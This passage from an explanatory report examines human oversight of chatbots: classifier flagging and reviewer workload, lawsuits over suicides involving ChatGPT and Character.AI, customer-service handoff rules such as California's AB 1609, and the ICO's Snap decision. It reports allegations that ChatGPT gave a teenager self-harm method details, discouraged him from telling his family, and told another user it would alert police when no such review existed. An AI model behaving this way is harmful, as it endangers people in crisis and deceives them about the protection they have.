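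A reviewer can judge the last three rows from one image but needs many for the first, because a single picture of players from one ethnic group proves nothing. A team that measured only diversity would have seen its score improve as the historical images got worse. The same can happen with text. If a bank finds that its chatbot gives short answers to people who write in a dialect, it might add an instruction to explain everything to those customers in simple words. The answers would get longer, but many customers would find them condescending. The bank should have speakers of the dialect judge the new replies before release, and repeat the original paired test to check that the fix has not just replaced one difference with another.

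## Flagging dangerous conversations for human review

Finding bias may require comparing thousands of conversations, but a single conversation can show that somebody's life is in danger. Popular chatbots have too many conversations for people to read, so software has to choose which ones they see. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI and Character.AI, whose app lets users chat with fictional characters, allege that the companies' safeguards failed users in crisis. In some of the cases against OpenAI, they allege that software detected the danger and nobody acted.

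### From a message to an intervention

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores each message for how likely it is to involve self-harm, violence or another danger. The deployer sets a threshold, and the software flags any message that scores above it. Some flags trigger an automatic response, such as blocking a reply or showing a crisis line number. Others go into a queue, where a reviewer reads the conversation and decides whether to close the case, suspend the account, alert a relative or call the police.

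Suppose a student tells a homework chatbot at 11 PM that she can't see the point of going on. The message scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.5, so it goes into the queue for human review. At 11:40, a reviewer reads her earlier messages, sees that she has been saying goodbye to friends, and alerts the person she had named as an emergency contact. With a threshold of 0.7, nobody would have read the message. If the reviewers went home at 6 PM, the message would have waited until morning. If the reviewer could only suspend accounts, he could have done little except cut off her access to the chatbot she was confiding in.

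### How many reviewers the work takes

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

Real flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

False flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Total: 10,890

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are dangerous, because the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, which outnumber the dangerous ones 999 to 1. A reviewer who handles 200 flags in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. At that rate, the deployer needs 55 reviewers every day, and has to employ 77 if they work five days a week. Hiring more reviewers won't help with the 100 dangerous conversations that the classifier misses.

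The deployer can move the threshold, but it then exchanges one kind of error for the other. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. These figures are also invented:

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed each day |
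|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 255 |
| Middle | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 55 |
| High | 700 | 999 | 41% | 9 |

The high threshold misses 300 dangerous conversations a day, compared with 100 at the lower threshold. A manager who sees only the share of flags that are real would still choose the high threshold because it looks more efficient.

A second automatic check can reduce the load while adding fewer missed conversations. If it reads the whole conversation behind each of the 10,890 flags, keeps 95% of the real ones and discards 80% of the false ones, reviewers receive 2,853 flags, of which 30% are real. Fifteen people can handle that number, but the second check would wrongly discard 45 real flags.

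A team that works only office hours could clear every flag within a day and still be too late for many of the people concerned. The original 10,890 flags arrive at an average of about 450 an hour, and a reviewer can read 25 an hour, so at least 19 reviewers have to be on duty around the clock.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

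ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate for suicidal planning or intent still held, it would apply to about 1.35 million people a week. Even with a perfect classifier and only one review per person each week, OpenAI would need about 965 reviewers working every day, each completing 200 reviews.

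These estimates are less certain than they look, because small detection errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. If the true share were 0.10%, a classifier that caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else would produce an estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI cautioned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot for help.

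### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. He used GPT-4o, but the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy came out two weeks after his death and cannot have played a part.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, gives the most detailed public account of the alleged flags. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph that pointed to an immediate plan, and OpenAI's moderation software allegedly gave it a self-harm score of 0%.

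According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of these conversations, although ChatGPT would refuse a request for the full text of a copyrighted book. The lawyers also allege that the chatbot gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs, and offered to draft a suicide note.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in its November 2025 court reply that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

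The same log could contain both those 100 referrals and the alleged harmful replies. The chatbot wrote the referrals itself, so they don't show whether anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. Probably nobody was supposed to know. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued, describes human review of users who plan to harm others, but for users at risk of harming themselves it describes a trained model, automatic blocking and referrals to crisis lines.

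The court has not yet established which scores existed while Adam was alive. Outside developers can also run OpenAI's moderation software, so a score in a complaint isn't necessarily one the company saw at the time. OpenAI's internal logs could settle this.

If the alleged counts are right, a very simple rule that alerted a reviewer after ten flags for the same user in a week would have brought the case to a person's attention by April at the latest. The rule would also pick out novelists, nurses and people researching a relative's illness, so a person would have to read the conversation before anyone acted.

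### Safeguards in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The company also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content and failed to block it.

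This admission establishes a general fault, though not that the fault caused any particular death.

A model can pass short tests and still fail in longer conversations. The law firm Edelson PC cites OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% on tests that the firm believes used single prompts, but 73.5% on later tests with several rounds of conversation. The later tests may have been harder in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to length.

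The lawyers and OpenAI disagree about what the chatbot should do at this point. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation, which they see as a way to keep people engaged. OpenAI says its empathic approach is meant to steer people towards help. A flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, but a chatbot that stays in the conversation needs safeguards that still work after hundreds of messages.

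### Cases in which people reviewed the account

Two other cases against OpenAI or involving its users are different because reviewers did look at the account.

In one lawsuit, an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, she alleges that an automated safety flag shut the man's account in August 2025 and that OpenAI restored it after a human review. She says she sent the company a formal abuse notice in November. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts. If her allegation about the review is true, a person reversed a safer automated decision,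 though the reviewer may have had a good reason that the complaint leaves out.

The other case is much better documented. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's software had detected the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and reviewers had examined it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed in a letter to the Canadian government that the company banned the account but did not tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees had debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard.

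The ban did not keep the killer off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the killer's name became public, and CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says the killer kept using ChatGPT through various accounts.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current rules. The company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and its reviewers no longer have to find a stated target, method and time before making a referral. OpenAI thereby admitted that the old rule was too narrow for this case. But that judgment benefits from hindsight, and the letter does not give the number of other accounts the new rule would send to the police. If hundreds of harmless users wrote similar things, the decision in June 2025 was harder than it seems today.

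### How well people judge what software flags

Research on other kinds of work suggests that adding a reviewer often helps less than one might expect. One reason is automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

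Wrong advice from software can mislead experienced professionals too. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (cited by Kasneci and Kasneci).

Fatigue adds to the problem. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the next. Reviewers who read distressing conversations all day also face emotional strain.

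Even rested reviewers miss more real cases when most of the flags they check are false alarms. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in images similar to baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. If reviewers missed 30% of the 900 real flags in the invented example, the classifier and the reviewers together would catch 630 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations.

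A deployer also cannot count on reviewers to remove bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still affected the results.

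None of these experiments involved chatbot conversations about suicide, so their percentages don't directly apply to such conversations, which may well be harder to judge than whether an image contains a tool. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

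A deployer can apply these findings by having reviewers take regular breaks and record a judgement before they see the classifier's score. Adding invented dangerous conversations to the queue tests the reviewers and makes real danger feel less rare to them. The deployer should also have reviewers judge some conversations that the classifier did not flag, and run paired tests on both the classifier and the reviewers.

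### Time, evidence and authority

Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional oversight" when a reviewer lacks enough time, evidence or authority. They recommend giving reviewers a minimum amount of time for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and a clear way to override the system.

The Raine case suggests how long a serious review can take. Edelson PC alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If the average message had 50 words, one day's conversation would be 32,500 words long and take over two hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer with 2.4 minutes could read about 600 words.

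An automatic summary would save most of the reading time, but the reviewer would then depend on one program to flag the conversation and another to describe it. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell if it leaves out the message that matters. A reasonable compromise is to show the summary beside the flagged messages, link each statement in it to the original, and give reviewers more time for conversations with repeated flags.

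Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they had enough evidence to ban the account, but the rules did not let them refer it to the police. They needed a senior person who could approve an exception and take responsibility if the alarm was false. More reviewers or better software would not have changed the rules.

A hurried reviewer will still catch some people whom software alone would miss, which is a good reason to keep such reviewers. Such limited review does not justify telling users, courts or the public that people are watching over dangerous conversations.

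False confidence of this kind may have had terrible consequences for Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in August 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the lawsuit over his death. His mother's lawyers allege that ChatGPT had told him it would escalate imminent suicide plans for police intervention. They allege that he spent hours describing such plans on the day he died, that nobody came, and that no human review system existed at all. In a post later that month, OpenAI described a human review system for threats to others but said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the lawyers describe the transcript accurately, ChatGPT had told Enneking about a safeguard that did not exist.

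Before release, deployers can test the chatbot by asking it who reads its conversations and what happens in an emergency. A wrong answer to either question should stop the launch.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has since trained its models to respond better and involved people in more cases. The company announced plans in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and to introduce parental controls. The controls arrived in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about signs of acute distress. The Florida Attorney General, who is suing OpenAI, objects that linking is voluntary and that even linked parents get alerts only in limited situations.

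In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest GPT-5 model followed the company's policies in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The company also estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the conversations and set the standard for a good reply.

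OpenAI later added safety summaries, which carry information about a risk forward so the model can take it into account. The company reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. A mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later conversations.

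The biggest change to human review came in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult can nominate another adult, who has to accept. The process then has four steps:

1. Software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
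3. Trained reviewers examine the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. It contains no transcript.

This fills much of the gap in the August 2025 arrangements, because a person now reviews some self-harm cases and can act on them. But it helps only users who set it up in advance, and the most isolated people may have nobody to nominate. OpenAI's announcement gives a target for speed but no results, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers meet the target or how many serious cases never reach them.

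### The lawsuits so far

A California court has coordinated many of the private suits against OpenAI into a single proceeding. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because early filings often omit important facts, though the company's replies may omit them too.

States have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. In September, a judge sent it back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

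On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that some of its safeguards are easy to get around and that it collected children's data without proper consent. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

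The cases against Character.AI went further before they ended. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in Florida after her teenage son died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. At that stage, a judge decides whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

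A trial might have answered that question, but the companies agreed in principle to settle, as Nolan reported in January in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The agreement covered five cases, and ABC 17 News said its terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that related cases came from Colorado, New York and Texas. Without a trial, the public has no finding on what Character.AI's software detected or whether anyone at the company reviewed it.

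Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, alleges that other harmful features remained available to them. One lets users set up stories between AI characters, some of them explicit. Ending open-ended chat for children is still a much stronger measure than better flagging because it doesn't depend on a classifier detecting each child in danger, though the company does need to know which users are children.

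The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, it said a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive users' accounts and data, except those of users under 18. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. People had told these chatbots intimate things, and probably few expected another company to acquire their conversations.

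### Privacy and unwanted police visits

To catch more of the dangerous conversations, a company has to let its staff read more private conversations. In the invented example, reviewers would open 9,990 harmless conversations a day to find 900 dangerous ones. Many of the harmless ones would be about grief, illness or crime fiction. Al-Sibai describes how users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats against others to the police. People who fear that a stranger will read their messages may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them may have nobody else to tell.

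Police officers who arrive unannounced can also frighten someone in a mental-health crisis, and the encounter may turn violent. If the deployer sent the police after every flag, about eleven of every twelve visits would be to people who were not in danger. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

This objection can be partly answered. Human review before any report would remove many false alarms, although the experiments suggest it would also miss some real cases. The deployer can limit what reviewers see, record every time they open a conversation, and delete the flag when they find no danger. It can also respond in stages, starting with a crisis line, then turning to a contact the user chose, and calling the police only for immediate danger. Trusted Contact follows this approach by asking for consent in advance and not sharing the transcript.

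Consent is harder to handle when the user is a child. A parent is often the best person to help, but for some teenagers the parent is the source of the danger. Automatically alerting that parent could make things worse, so reviewers need someone else to contact, such as a child-protection service.

The law on when a company must warn anyone is also unsettled. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling against OpenAI would give every large chatbot company a reason to report more users, while a ruling in its favour would leave companies largely free to set their own reporting policies.

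Better figures would help courts and companies decide how much review is justified. O'Leary promised further work on transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, but neither the letter nor the August 2025 post says how many reports OpenAI made or how many were mistaken. OpenAI could publish how many conversations its staff read, how many they referred, how long each step took, and how often the police or a trusted contact found someone in real danger.

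## Transferring customers to a human agent

Most customers who need a human agent have a problem the chatbot isn't solving, such as a double charge on their bill or an account they can't get into, and are in no danger. How well the transfer works depends on when the chatbot hands over, what the agent can see and what the agent is allowed to do.

### From the chatbot to the agent

An electricity company takes a customer's March payment twice. She tells its chatbot, which explains how to read a bill. She rephrases the complaint and gets the same explanation.

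The software should recognise a customer's request for a person, whether she types "agent" or "can I please talk to someone". Some customers don't know they can ask, so the company also needs triggers that work without a request. The chatbot can offer an agent after a customer rejects two replies, or when she contacts it again about the same problem within a few days.

The company can also send certain subjects straight to a person, and billing disputes are an obvious choice. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York City officials cite a Gartner survey from 2023. Among chatbot users in that survey, the resolution rate was 58% for returns and cancellations but only 17% for billing disputes. Chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, but resolving a dispute often requires permission to refund money, which many companies don't give their chatbots.

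The agent should receive the whole conversation, the customer's account, and a list of anything the chatbot looked up or changed. Without this record, the customer has to start again. A summary written by a language model saves reading time, but it can omit important details. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer to withhold her April payment until the company settles a dispute over her March bill. The summary "customer disputes March bill" would be accurate, but the agent would not know about the advice, and the customer could be charged a late fee. The agent should therefore see the exact words of any advice or promise the chatbot gave.

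Brinsa warns that a transferred customer is still stuck if the agent can neither refund the money nor reach a colleague who can. To avoid this, the electricity company could let every agent refund a duplicate payment of up to £200 immediately. For larger amounts, the agent would pass the case to a named supervisor with a deadline, and remain responsible for telling the customer the result.

### How giving up counts as success

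Many companies judge a support chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human agent. Containment matters because agents cost money. But a customer who closes the chat in frustration counts towards the rate just as much as one whose problem the chatbot solved.

In this invented example, a company makes the option to reach an agent harder to find:

| Per 1,000 conversations | Agent easy to reach | Agent hard to reach |
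|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 500 | 520 |
| Customer believes a wrong answer | 50 | 60 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 320 |
| Customer reaches an agent | 300 | 100 |
| **Containment rate** | **70%** | **90%** |
| Problems solved, if agents solve 90% of theirs | 770 | 610 |

The containment rate rises by 20 percentage points, and 160 more customers leave with an unsolved problem. If each conversation with an agent costs $6, the company saves $1,200. A manager who sees only containment and cost will think the change was a success.

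The supplier's contract can help or hinder transfers to a human agent. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This spares deployers from paying Zendesk for those failures, but any supplier that earns money only when no agent steps in has a reason to prefer fewer transfers. The deployer should therefore check how the supplier decides that a conversation was resolved.

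Counting repeat contacts is a useful check. New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to count, at least once a year, the automated conversations that were resolved without a transfer and those involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa points out that the second figure includes customers who come back but not those who give up for good. It also leaves out customers who believed a wrong answer, because they have no reason to return until the mistake causes them a problem.

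A company can find both groups by taking a random sample of contained conversations, comparing each answer with its policy, and checking the customer's account to see whether the refund or correction went through. It can then ask the customers whether they still have the problem. A few hundred conversations a month would be enough to distinguish the two columns of the table.

### The CFPB's warning about bank chatbots

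In a 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described customers stuck in loops, complaining that chatbots repeated unhelpful text and offered no way to reach a person. The country's ten largest commercial banks all used chatbots by then. The CFPB also warned that a chatbot might fail to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction. Missing a dispute can matter more than the wasted time, because US law requires a bank to investigate certain errors once a customer reports them.

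The report is now mainly of historical interest because many of the chatbots it covered followed scripts. It was also a study, so it could not require banks to offer a human agent.

The Biden administration later promised action against these "doom loops", and in 2025 two US senators proposed a bill that would let customers insist on a transfer to a call centre in the United States. By June 2026 neither had produced a federal right to a human agent, according to an analysis quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026).

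### Two companies that brought people back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

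The bank reversed the cuts in August. It said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them keep their roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave.

The bank admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed, but not that its voice system gave wrong answers or that any customer lost money. If the union was right about the overtime, customers probably waited longer, but neither side published waiting times. The bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls has the same weakness as a containment rate, since a caller who hangs up on the voice system also reduces the number of calls staff receive.

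Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence that the assistant solved customers' problems than the share of chats handled without a human agent alone, though both can partly result from customers giving up.

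In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a human, and Klarna began recruiting remote human agents, starting with a small pilot. The AI assistant still handled most enquiries, so headlines saying Klarna had abandoned AI were wrong.

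Siemiatkowski's admission of poor service is credible because it contradicted Klarna's earlier publicity. But Klarna did not identify any customers who had paid a wrong charge or missed a deadline because of the assistant, and its statements don't show whether there were any.

### California's fifteen minutes

California has gone further than the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), prohibits these businesses from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human and requires them to disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

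During business hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for a human agent. The company must then make a good-faith effort to either connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once they are connected, it must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total waiting time under an hour.

The bill's original limits were much stricter. In March 2026, it required a connection within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten, according to Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The limit had become 15 minutes by the time the bill passed the Assembly, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*.

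Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that fixed times ignore ordinary swings in demand. This objection is serious. A hypothetical airline has 40 agents, who can each help six customers an hour, or 240 in total. Usually 160 customers an hour ask for an agent, and nobody waits long. Then a storm closes an airport, and for two hours, 600 customers an hour ask for an agent.

The queue now grows by 360 people an hour. After ten minutes, 60 people are waiting, and the agents need 15 minutes to serve them, so everyone who asks for an agent after that will wait too long. To stay within the limit for the whole two hours, the airline would need about 89 agents, more than twice its normal staff.

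Offering appointments solves most of this problem. After two hours, 720 people are waiting. Once demand returns to normal, the agents can help 80 extra customers an hour and clear the queue in nine hours, which fits within a ten-hour business day. A stranded passenger may find tomorrow's appointment useless, but the airline doesn't have to employ 49 more people in case of a storm. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies or circumstances beyond a company's control.

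InternetWorks, an industry group, argued that the time limits would push agents to prioritise speed over solving the customer's problem. That could happen, particularly if managers reward agents for finishing quickly. The group's claims that the bill would cover free apps and require phone support were weaker. By the June version that the Senate committee analysed, the bill excluded services with a free option and did not require companies without phone support to introduce it.

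Reason Foundation also objected that the March bill didn't require companies to record how long customers waited, which would leave prosecutors to rely on complaints. The final law doesn't require this either, and a company meets its good-faith standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply. One long wait might therefore prove little, and a prosecutor may have to show that the company's whole system was inadequate.

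Reason Foundation preferred a standard based on whether customers' problems are resolved. This is a better goal, but someone would have to decide what counts as resolved, and a company that decided for itself could repeat the mistakes of the containment rate. Waiting time is easier to measure, so California could have kept its time limits and required companies to log waiting times.

Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under this law. The law doesn't specify whether each delayed customer counts as a separate violation. If each one does, 1,000 delayed customers could cost a company almost $10 million, but if a whole month of bad service counts as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a company of this size.

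Even 15 minutes may be too long for many people. In a survey of 594 consumers, cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. A company can therefore comply with the law even if many of its customers give up before reaching a person.

### New York City's proposal and the European rule

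New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026. The city called it the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the city's rule would apply to any company doing business there. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* reports that it would also cover old-fashioned phone menus and require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human.

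According to Brinsa, the draft describes a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If no agent is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may offer an alternative, such as an email address, a contact form or a callback with a stated timeframe. A business that offers no route to a person would have to prove that it was not breaking the rule.

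The proposal regulates what happens before the transfer more strictly than California's law does. Repeatedly and unreasonably sending customers to irrelevant menus, or giving them irrelevant or erroneous answers, would be a violation. The proposal is weaker on timing because it has no equivalent of California's 15-minute limit. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and later violations, and businesses would owe restitution to the customers they harmed.

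The required records would distinguish customers who reached an agent from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative. But they wouldn't show whether the agent corrected the charge, as Chatbots Behaving Badly, the website that published Brinsa's article, points out.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the department needs a rule because it currently can't act against an unconscionable practice, one that takes unfair advantage of consumers, until it completes a long rulemaking process. The law firm still listed the chatbot rule as a proposal on 17 November, two days before the public hearing.

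The EU right to speak to a person instead of a chatbot is narrower than some reports suggest. In July 2026, Wilson wrote in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that shoppers would soon be able to speak to someone by phone under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing. These are almost certainly the rules in Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026 and covers financial services sold at a distance, not problems such as a late parcel. If a firm uses online tools to explain a contract, the customer can ask for a person before signing, and "in justified cases" afterwards.

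### Customers who never ask for a person

A right to a transfer can help customers who know the chatbot has failed them. The electricity customer can see two payments on her bank statement, so she will ask for an agent if she knows how. A time limit also reduces the advantage of customers who have more time to argue with a chatbot.

A transfer button does much less for the 50 customers in the first column of the table who believed a wrong answer, because they think the chatbot has solved their problem and see no reason to press it. Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot and spoke to an airline employee on the same day, but still flew without learning that the chatbot's answer was wrong. People in a crisis may not ask for help either, so deployers also need software that flags dangerous conversations.

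Once an agent confirms a customer's report that the chatbot gave a wrong answer, staff should correct the source of the error and search the logs for everyone else who received the same answer. If the electricity company's chatbot told 40 people to hold back their April payment, staff could use one customer's complaint to find all 40 and cancel their late fees.

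## What regulators found about risk assessment and safeguards

A customer who wins a refund doesn't learn whether the company considered the danger before it launched its chatbot. A regulator can demand the company's documents to find out. It can act only under the laws it enforces, which may also let it order changes, suspend the service or fine the company. The best-documented final decisions about chatbots rest on data-protection law, which governs how companies use information about people.

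### Snapchat's My AI

British law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe what the company will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk would remain, the company has to consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, before it starts.

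Snap, which owns Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all British users on 19 April. The first risk assessment was dated 24 February, three days before the launch to subscribers. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17.

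The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows why the power to demand records matters. The ICO first asked Snap informally for its risk assessment, and Snap replied that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". A customer would have got no further, but the ICO issued a formal information notice on 19 May 2023. Snap sent the latest version a week later, then three earlier ones with parts blacked out, and then complete copies on 5 June.

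All four versions of the assessment rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as "accepted". With that rating, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. Snap said the rating was a recording error, and a senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had judged the risk to be medium. The ICO accepted this, but remarked that such an important error had appeared four times without anyone correcting it.

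In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found the four assessments inadequate because they did not properly consider how generative AI might change what people shared, the risks of advertising to teenagers, or the large-scale handling of sensitive data. The first two identified no extra protection for children, although Snap had written that the risks were worse for them. Three of the four relied on a warning against sharing confidential information, which Snap later removed from the notice users saw when they first opened My AI.

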